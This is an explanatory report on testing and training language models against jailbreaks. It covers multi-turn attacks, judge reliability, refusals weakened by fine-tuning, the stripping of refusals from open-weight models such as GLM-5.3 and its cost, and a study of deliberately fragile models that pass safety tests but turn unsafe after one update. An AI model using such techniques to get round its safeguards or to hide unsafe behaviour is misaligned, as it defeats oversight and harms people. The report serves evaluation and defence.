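A rule that ignores content and labels every adversarial input unsafe and every other input safe gets 71,972 + 175,442 = 247,414 of the 327,714 safety labels right, or 75.5%. Labeling everything safe would get only 60.0% right. Form is therefore a useful clue during training, even though the rule mislabels all 21,076 safe adversarial inputs as unsafe and 59,224 plainly worded unsafe inputs as safe. In WildJailbreak, 51% of the jailbreak-form requests and 50% of the direct ones are harmful, so the same rule would do barely better than chance.

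Kasundra and colleagues do not directly test whether their classifier learned this shortcut. They report results for each label separately, with no breakdown for inputs that are safe but adversarial. Their benchmark of AI agents' work has a similar imbalance, with 2,411 unsafe adversarial examples and 746 safe ones, so a classifier using the shortcut could also score well there.

However, AprielGuard's false positive rate on that benchmark shows that it did not rely heavily on the shortcut there. The benchmark contains 1,773 safe examples, of which 746 are adversarial. A classifier that relied entirely on form would wrongly flag those 746, or 42% of the safe examples. AprielGuard flagged only about 2%. Even if all of its mistakes were on adversarial examples, it flagged no more than about 6% of them, allowing for rounding. But the benchmark resembles only part of the training data. Among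 standalone prompts, where the imbalance is greatest, 86% of the adversarial training examples were unsafe. Separate results for safe adversarial prompts of this kind would show whether the classifier handles them equally well.

### Reasoning training can weaken refusals

Training the main model further doesn't change a separate classifier's weights, but it can undo some of the model's own refusal training. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The three-billion-parameter model fulfilled 10.0% of 300 harmful test requests before the fine-tuning and 20.3% after it. The seven-billion-parameter model went from 13.3% to 25.3%.

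The effect is not universal. The researchers looked for cases in which safety got worse while reasoning stayed the same or improved. They found none in a larger Qwen2.5 model, in Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or when they trained the smallest Qwen model on a different mathematics dataset. Reasoning got worse in some of these experiments, so not all of them are evidence that the model still refused as reliably as before.

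After the training, a simple probe of the two affected models' internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but the models no longer reliably refused the harmful ones.

The proposed remedy limits how far the new training can move that internal activity. The researchers recorded it for 520 harmful requests, once with a refusal and once with the start of a harmful answer, and took the average difference as a "safety direction" in each layer of the model. During reasoning training, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

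*L* = *L*₀ + γ × (average of *d*² over the chosen layers)

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary training loss, *d* is how far a layer's activity has moved along the safety direction, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring *d* penalizes movement either way. For the smaller model, the first choice of layers didn't work because the change persisted in layers the penalty didn't cover, so the researchers had to extend it to 14 layers.

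With the penalty, the smaller model fulfilled 10.0% of the harmful requests and the larger one 11.3%, so both were at least as safe as before the reasoning training. The effect on reasoning was mixed. On a set of graduate-level science questions, ordinary reasoning training raised the larger model's score from 33.3% to 35.7%, but with the penalty it scored 31.3%. On one mathematics competition, its score rose from 10.4% to 15.0%. The method needs no new safety examples beyond the requests that define the direction, so it takes little work to try. But the researchers tested harmful requests in plain form, so the results do not show whether the penalty also preserves resistance to jailbreaks.

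## Testing whether the training worked

After training, a developer attacks the model again to see whether the attack success rate has fallen. A lower rate can mean that the model has become harder to misuse or that the test was too easy. A sound test uses attacks that were not in the training data, attackers who adapt to the defense, and long conversations as well as single messages. It also includes legitimate requests and a comparison of the judge model's verdicts with human ones.

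### Attacks the model has not seen

Testing on held-out examples is not enough if they closely resemble the training examples. The model trained on all of WildJailbreak, for example, resisted jailbreaks from the generator that produced its training data much better than jailbreaks that people wrote.

The same request can also end up in both the training and test sets. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, collected 563,216 answers from 16 models to train safety classifiers. Up to 16 models had answered each question, so the researchers kept all answers to a question in the same set. Otherwise, a classifier could have scored well by memorizing questions.

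A stricter test is to leave whole attack methods out of the training data, as CHASE did with five. A cybersecurity developer could also leave out a whole subject, such as industrial control systems, to see whether the model applies the policy to tasks it wasn't trained on.

The test requests also have to be ones the model should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation, some of which asked for tips on adult dating apps or how paid adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. The earlier evaluation had reported attack success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering most of these prompts was not clearly a failure. A cybersecurity test would have the same fault if it counted answers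 to questions about historical vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's policy lists as benign, as successful attacks.

A fixed set of attacks is a weak test, even if the attacks are new and well chosen. A real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else, and one who knows how the defense works can aim at its weak points. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that attacks adapted in these ways in 2025 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defenses tested, although the original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

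### Long conversations

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models. The Cisco researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts. The multi-turn attacks might begin with harmless questions and escalate, or split a request into parts and reassemble the answers. On average, single prompts succeeded 13.1% of the time and multi-turn attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time.

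| Model | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7 | 87.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7 | 86.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1 | 79.7 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4 | 48.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4 | 39.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 25.9 | 1.7 |

A model's single-turn result was a poor guide to its multi-turn result. Single-turn attacks succeeded equally often on Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b, but multi-turn attacks succeeded much more often on Phi-4. Gemma 3 1B did worse than either against single-turn attacks, but best of all eight models against multi-turn attacks. Chang and colleagues suggest that this reflects Google's emphasis on safety. But Gemma was also by far the smallest model tested, and it may have struggled to follow a long conversation well enough to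 produce the harmful output.

The comparison also confounds the length of the conversation with the number of attempts. An attacker in a conversation can change approach after each reply and so gets several attempts, while an attacker with a single prompt gets one. Giving the single-prompt attacker as many attempts as the other attacker has messages would show how much of the gap comes from the conversation itself.

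Cisco ran these tests with one of the AI security products it sells, and its report recommends that organizations buy such products. Cisco also used a judge model to determine which attacks had succeeded. These are reasons for some caution about the exact figures, but the direction of the results is believable because CHASE's training on single messages had also done little against PAIR.

SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, tested its open-weight model A.X K2 on 224 adversarial prompts in Korean, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026). The prompts came from the company's annotators and an in-house red-teaming event, and 78% were multi-turn conversations. The median length was six messages and the longest was 78. GPT-5 judged the answers.

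Users can have A.X K2 answer directly or reason first. Attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time without reasoning and 33.9% with it. In the malicious-use category, the rate rose from 15.8% to 52.6%. Reasoning lowered the success rate of attacks on GLM-5.1 from 66.1% to 40.6% and made almost no difference for Qwen3.5. A developer needs to test every mode that users can select, because results from one mode or model do not apply to another.

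### Sampling error

A.X K2's two rates correspond to 27 and 76 successful attacks out of 224. A different set of 224 prompts of the same kind would have given somewhat different counts. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attacks and *z* is 1.96, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

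If further training reduced the successes to 12, the observed rate would be 5.4%, with an interval from about 3% to 9%. The developer could not tell from this test alone whether the true rate was 4% or 8%. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many prompts.

For A.X K2's actual results, the intervals are about 8% to 17% without reasoning and 28% to 40% with it, too far apart for chance to be a plausible explanation. SK Telecom counted the few requests that got no reply as successful attacks, but this is unlikely to account for a difference of 49 prompts. The difference for Qwen3.5 was only two prompts out of 224, which could easily be due to chance.

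The formula assumes the prompts are independent, so if some are near-duplicates, the true interval is wider than the calculated one. The formula also accounts only for sampling error. The interval doesn't describe the risk in real use, because nobody has a random sample of the attacks the model will face.

### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

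1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Yet a model with that 1% failure rate would resist every attack in a 224-attack test about one time in ten. A perfect score on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that the model would withstand a patient attacker. On a hosted model, monitoring might stop such an attacker before the hundredth try, but an open-weight model has no such safeguard.

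The formula can overstate the danger because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, but repeating the requests gains nothing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* tested the effect of this spread by giving two Llama 2 models the same harmful requests many times, varying how random the models' answers were. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. However, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from having almost no chance to having a small one.

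Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method called SABER, which fits a statistical distribution to a small number of tries and can estimate the success rate after 1,000 tries from 100 samples. The paper also cites research showing that developers need to run a safety test several times just to measure how much its results normally vary.

Published comparisons of attacks sometimes ignore the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The paper also reports an experiment that repeated plain harmful requests 50 times against Llama 2 7B, with very random sampling,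 and succeeded with 83% of them. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of the new attack's apparent strength may therefore have come from repetition.

### How far to trust the judge

A judge model's precision is the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges on 596 answers that people had labeled. One judge was a classifier trained for the purpose, and the other three were small general models that Gao prompted to act as judges.

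Gao's figures imply that people rated about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column shows the success rate each judge would have reported for the same answers.

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Implied success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 |

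High precision alone does not make a judge reliable. A developer who used the smallest Qwen model as judge would have reported a nearly perfect defense. Larger judges may do much better, and some of the missed harm could be due to the wording of the prompts, which Gao did not tune.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, very close to the human figure. The correction does not account for low recall, and it is risky for well-defended models because precision falls as harmful answers become rarer. Almost half of the answers in Gao's set were harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rates on a model that gave harmful answers to only 2% of attacks, it would report a success rate of about 18%, and only about one flag in nine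 would be correct. The real distortion should be smaller, since plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the harmless answers in Gao's set. A developer should still measure precision on the model under test rather than use a published figure.

The errors can also differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the expected reported rate as

reported rate = recall × *α* + false-positive rate × (1 − *α*),

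where *α* is the true success rate. In its example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on one model, it reports a 60% success rate. With 76% and 16% on the other, it reports 46%. The second model looks safer, but only the judge's mistakes differ.

This could also happen when a developer compares a model before and after safety training. The training changes how the model writes, perhaps adding explanations and partial help to its refusals, and the new style may be easier or harder for the judge to assess.

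Attacks can make it even harder to judge whether an answer is harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a judge model had flagged as harmful in tests of four open-weight models. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of attack and model. They concluded that these judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

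These figures come from people labelling only answers that a judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so they do not show that judges are wrong about half of all answers. Some of the attacks also search for answers that a judge will flag. One of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts at a request. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one out of 1,000 harmless answers. The attack then counts as a success even though the model gave no harmful help. Repeated attempts therefore increase both real and false successes, so a developer who reports results for many attempts should have people read the flagged answers.

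Judges also often disagree with each other. Jeon and colleagues ran seven judges on the same answers and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.23 overall and only 0.095 when the attacker had split a request into harmless-looking parts. Splitting requests is a common way to disguise intent, so current judges are least consistent on attacks that a cybersecurity developer may most need them to judge.

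Dropping the disputed answers raised the kappa to 0.805 but removed 45% of the data. This may be sensible for training a classifier, but in a test it would remove many of the borderline answers a developer most needs to know about.

### Two models with the same average

*K2-Horizon* (November 2026) shows why tests should include legitimate requests as well as attacks. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence compared the largest model in its new open family with its predecessor, K2-V2, on about 16,000 prompts from 88 safety tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, so a higher over-refusal score means less over-refusal.

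| Area | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-refusal | 0.637 | 0.800 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Average of all tasks | 0.901 | 0.901 |

The averages are identical, but K2-Horizon refuses far fewer legitimate requests and resists fewer attacks. If the scores are read as simple success rates, K2-Horizon would answer 163 more of every 1,000 legitimate requests, but 82 of every 1,000 jailbreaks would succeed instead of 33. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each successful one does, which the average doesn't take into account. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. The suite has 20 tasks on jailbreaks and ten on over-refusal, and a different balance could have put either model ahead.

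The drop in the cybersecurity and privacy score is harder to interpret because the score also covers whether a model protects secrets, where K2-V2 was particularly strong. But K2-Horizon scored only 0.760 on a set of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the K2 Team describes offensive cybersecurity as the model's weakest area of direct harm.

The two models also differ in many other ways, including their pre-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training. To find out whether a set of adversarial data worked, a developer has to train otherwise identical models with and without it, as the WildJailbreak researchers did.

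Measured over-refusal depends heavily on which legitimate requests are tested. K2-Horizon's over-refusal score of 0.800 is an average over ten tasks, but the model refused about half the requests in two collections of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones. In a separate agent test, it refused none of 57 legitimate tasks. That is encouraging, but a model that refused 5% of such tasks would still have about a one in 20 chance of refusing none of 57.

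The agent test also included 194 openly malicious tasks. K2-Horizon fully refused only 58.2% of them, although its average score for refusing harmful requests in chat was 0.976. It did worst on tasks where the harm lay in actions such as running malicious code, refusing 23.1% of them. The other models in the comparison had similar trouble with malicious code. Good results in chat are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent that can run commands, which is how an attacker would probably want to use it.

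The K2 Team tried each chat prompt once, with no attacker adapting to the model's answers, and says the scores are likely optimistic for that reason. Using the same prompts and judge for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the absolute attack success rates are best treated as minimums.

### How much a success matters

An attack success rate counts a paragraph of textbook knowledge the same as a working exploit for an unknown flaw if the judge considers both harmful. *K2-Horizon* makes a finer distinction in its agent tests, where a judge model grades each attempt from 0 to 3. A 0 means no harmful help, 1 means general information, 2 means practical but incomplete help, and 3 means the attacker got something usable. The K2 Team counts the top two grades as harmful. On the openly malicious tasks, 34.0% of attempts reached one of these grades and 28.4% reached the highest, so when K2-Horizon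 gave harmful help, it usually gave the attacker something usable.

This scale grades how complete the help is, but not whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks takes that into account. It scores a jailbreak technique on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work. If the attacker has to sort a few good answers from many bad ones, the score is lower.
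- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a running attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets zero.

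The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is at level 0 whatever its other scores. A technique that unlocks only harmless requests inside the safety margin should therefore rank very low, even if it works every time.

Anthropic would rate a jailbreak that reveals the Log4Shell flaw as serious in 2021 but at level 0 today, because the capability gain would be smaller now. An ordinary test would count one successful attack in each case.

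Adding the scores can understate some dangers. A devastating technique that only one person knows scores zero for discoverability, and its total rises sharply if that person publishes it. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer cannot fix the weakness quickly.

Scoring capability gain requires someone who knows what current tools can do, so it would be hard to automate for thousands of answers. A developer could instead use a judge model to find possible successes and have security experts grade those. In a test like SK Telecom's, an expert could read all 12 successes in full. The 5.4% success rate would overstate the danger if all 12 repeated what any scanner reports. But if one contained a working exploit for an unknown flaw in common software, that would be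 a serious problem even at a much lower success rate.

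## Why refusal training does not hold once weights are public

An attack success rate applies only to the weights the developer tested. Everyone who uses a hosted model uses those weights, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights, and the developer's results then no longer apply.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

Tse and colleagues noted that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer control, monitor or withdraw it. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), adds that someone with the weights can remove the safety features, which takes much less money and skill than training a new model. The developer is unlikely to notice unless that person publishes the modified model.

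People get around the safeguards of hosted models too, through jailbreaks or the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But the developer of a hosted model can screen what customers submit and mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data. According to NTIA, these measures don't work reliably for models with public weights.

Repairs to an open-weight model don't reach the copies that people already have. When Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of every user. In *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the safety research organization FAR.AI warns that people with little skill can reuse one fixed piece of attack text on many different requests. DeepSeek could train a later version to resist that text, but it would still work on every copy of the old version.

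Once weights are public, one skilled person can also remove the refusals and share the modified copy with everyone else. On a hosted model, each attacker has to get past the safeguards, and the developer can respond after the first success. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of removing an open-weight model's refusals, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

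### Why refusal is easier to remove than knowledge

A model learns about computer security during pre-training, and legitimate work depends on that knowledge. The same understanding of memory errors helps a model write reliable code, repair a flaw or exploit one, so removing the harmful uses without damaging the legitimate ones is hard.

Models learn to refuse after pre-training, and from far less data. Llama 2 was pre-trained on about two trillion tokens of text. In the WildJailbreak experiments, it needed up to 60,000 safety examples to respond satisfactorily more than 95% of the time. Developers also try to limit how much post-training changes a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's predecessors, because large changes could damage its other abilities. A model that refuses is therefore still quite similar to one that would answer.

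Someone who wants to undo refusal training only has to change what the model does with knowledge it already has, not teach it anything about hacking. A model's behavior can change while its knowledge remains. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning training weakened two models' refusals, although their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

Removing refusals cannot give a model skills it never learned, so the danger depends on how capable the underlying model is.

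This also helps explain why people weaken refusals by accident. If a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples that all reward helpful answers, nothing in the data reinforces refusal. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) reviews several studies in which models became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. The damage was greater when the new data was unlike what the model had seen before, or when the researchers deliberately overtrained the model on it.

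Security teams have reason to fine-tune a general model, which may not know their tools or data. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) tested how this affects safety by fine-tuning seven open-weight models on a new dataset of 54,928 cybersecurity instructions with responses, on subjects such as malware analysis and simulated phishing. All seven became less safe under every type of attack tested. The largest published drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, whose score for resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions inserted into a model's input) fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

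Some of that training material covered offensive security, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning in general from the effect of the subject. The distinction may not matter much for a security team, because its own data would contain similar material. Zhu and colleagues found no loss of refusals in several of the models they tried. But a team that fine-tunes a model can't assume that its refusals are intact, and should rerun the safety tests afterwards.

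### What testing a model's answers cannot establish

Bakman and colleagues argue that no amount of questioning a model before release can establish how it will behave after someone updates it.

They start with a set of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), in which *x* is a request and *y* is an answer the model should never give to it. A model *f* is statically aligned if *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair in the set. It is robust to an update if it also stays aligned after one step of training on some dataset *V*:

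θ₊ = θ − α∇*L*(θ; *V*)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *L* for the training loss. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the step size α. Robustness requires the model to stay aligned for every step size. Without this requirement, staying aligned after one step would be a weak test, since ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps.

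The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. The toy model here has two weights and multiplies its input by both: *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. The table compares two such models before and after one training step. The training example has an input of 1 and pushes the output lower. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output is 1, and the step size is 0.01.

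| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 1.97 and 2.98 | 5.87 |
| 20 and 0.3 | 6 | 19.997 and 0.1 | 2.00 |

Both models start by multiplying every input by 6, so their outputs are identical. The same training step then affects them very differently, because each weight moves in proportion to the size of the other weight.

Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They write the last part of a network as *W*₂*W*₁*x*, then use an invertible matrix *A* to replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹. *A* and its inverse cancel out, so every answer stays the same, but the next training step has a different effect. They prove that for almost any update data, including harmless data, some *A* makes the model give a forbidden answer after one step. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this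 way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

The argument assumes that the tester sees only requests and answers, never the weights, and that the network has more parameters than it needs to produce its answers. The proof also replaces the real model with a simpler network that gives the same answers, and it excludes some degenerate cases. The biggest limitation is that the proof shows only that a fragile model can look exactly like a robust one, not that ordinary training produces fragile models.

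The researchers then built fragile versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, trained to behave safely before an update and unsafely after it. The update was a single training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. The next table shows the percentage of answers to AdvBench's harmful requests that a judge model rated safe.

| Model | Safe before the update (%) | Safe after the update (%) |
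| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Deliberately fragile Llama 3.2 3B | 95.4 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary Mistral 7B | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| Deliberately fragile Mistral 7B | 94.8 | 4.4 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one. On two other sets of requests, the fragile models gave unsafe answers about half the time after the update.

The effect was comparatively small after a single training step on mathematics problems, when the two fragile models still gave safe answers 92.3% and 85.3% of the time. With a step size ten times smaller, the researchers couldn't produce the effect. The language models also don't follow the construction in the proof exactly, so a sufficiently broad test might in principle detect them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model could add the test's questions to its training data.

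The ordinary models hardly changed after one step, and the researchers say it is an open question whether this extreme fragility ever arises by itself, so the paper is poor evidence that a single harmless update would make published models dangerous. It does provide good evidence that developers can't use refusal rates at release to show that a model will stay safe when users fine-tune it. It also gives people a reason to be wary of a modified model from an unknown source, even one that passes every safety test.

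Testers who have the weights can fine-tune the model themselves and test it again, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The results apply only to the updates they tried, and an attacker may try others.

### GLM-5.3

Removing a model's refusals matters more as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the cybersecurity abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, abilities that a company now keeps behind classifiers and vetted access will be available for download within about half a year.

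GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the clearest case so far. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that the company restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. Neither article reports how many adversarial examples Z.ai used, where it got them, or whether it included harmless requests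 that resemble malicious ones.

Most of these protections depend on Z.ai running the model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released the 320-billion-parameter model under an MIT license, which lets people use and change it with almost no conditions. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without screening or monitoring and without being a vetted partner.

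Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's refusal training in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, breaks the range down by technique and says Anthropic ran each variant 50 times.

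| What the attacker relied on | GLM-5.3 complied (%) | The same attack on hosted Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false account of the purpose | 64 | Claude refused |
| Control over how the model runs | 92 | Not possible |
| Changed weights | 100 | Not possible |

The three results have different causes. A false account of the purpose is ordinary disguised intent, which anyone can try on a hosted model. Better adversarial data might have lowered that 64%, though with 50 trials even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 50%. The other two attacks need access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. Claude resists them because it is hosted, which isn't evidence of whether Anthropic's refusal training would survive if the weights were public, and by the reasoning above it probably wouldn't.

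After Anthropic changed GLM-5.3's weights, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%. Its performance on science questions didn't drop. One would expect this if refusals are a learned tendency that someone can remove while leaving the knowledge in place.

The work cost about $4,400 in computing time, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. NTIA cites a 2023 study that put the cost for Llama 2-Chat 13B, a much smaller model, at under $200. Tse and colleagues expected the largest models to have some protection because they are expensive to run and retrain. Running GLM-5.3 requires data-center hardware, but $1,200 is a small sum for a criminal group, and only one person has to spend it. Vonk reports that modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

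### How far to trust a competitor's report

Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and does not publish its own weights. Vonk points out that Anthropic's report, which ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, could be both sincere and commercially convenient. The report's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is somewhat unfair, since the unmodified model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, but it is accurate for anyone willing to invent a cover story or download a modified copy.

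The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provides a partial check. According to Vonk, CAISI's September 17 assessment called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet but placed it about four months behind the best US models. The model looks closer to the frontier in Anthropic's comparison, which used ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Anthropic counted 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3 and 56 by Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected defenders.

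The same benchmark has produced very different scores for GLM-5.3.

| Source of the figure | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench (%) | Comparison model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 12.2 | 13.7 (Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai's launch figures | 54.4 | 78.0 (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | 61.1 | 100 (best US score) |

CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Mythos Preview was five months old when Anthropic published its report, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Both support the view that GLM-5.3 is roughly as capable as the best hosted models of a few months earlier.

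CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined the previous model's safeguards, found that they allowed it to help with exploit development. It added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around any safeguards it has. This agrees with Anthropic's results. CAISI has no model to sell, but it is a US government body assessing a Chinese company.

A separate objection is that the predicted harm has not appeared. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarizes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against the most alarming forecasts, which implied a quick wave of attacks. But a month is short, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no logs with its developer. Hugging Face's investigators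 had the intruder's full activity log and still didn't know which model was behind it. The lack of public attributions is therefore mainly evidence that investigators can rarely identify the model, and only weak evidence that attackers rarely use it.

### Kimi K3

An open-weight model can also help attackers even if no one removes its refusals. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, and TechInformed reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. This weakness was in the safeguards Moonshot supplied, and better training could have reduced it.

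The same assessment gives some idea of how much the model could help. Its hardest exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, from first reconnaissance to stolen data. The agencies estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Given initial access, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. According to CAISI, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11.

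The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the exercise makes attacks look easier than they would be against a well-run company. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once given a way in. They tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. The test therefore compares the models' capabilities rather than how much each would help an ordinary attacker.

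### What refusal training still achieves

GLM-5.3's original refusal rate of over 90% shows that refusal training can work well against someone who downloads a model, asks plainly for something harmful and gives up after a refusal. This covers impulsive and unskilled misuse, which can still do damage. The protection weakens as modified copies become easier to find, because a casual user can then download one of those instead.

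Refusals are also useful when the person holding the weights wants the model to keep refusing. A bank that runs an open-weight model as a customer assistant does not want to help customers write malware. It can keep the original refusals and add its own classifier. The bank's main risk is accidentally weakening the refusals when it fine-tunes the model on its own documents.

Most people can't run the largest models at home, so they use them through a hosting company. These users can't change the weights, and the host can screen requests and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. But each host decides whether to do so. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own servers, where a filter screened its use, with the official weights on another company's servers, which had no such filter. The model's own refusals were the main protection left on the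 unfiltered service, so the quality of the refusal training matters more there than on Moonshot's service.

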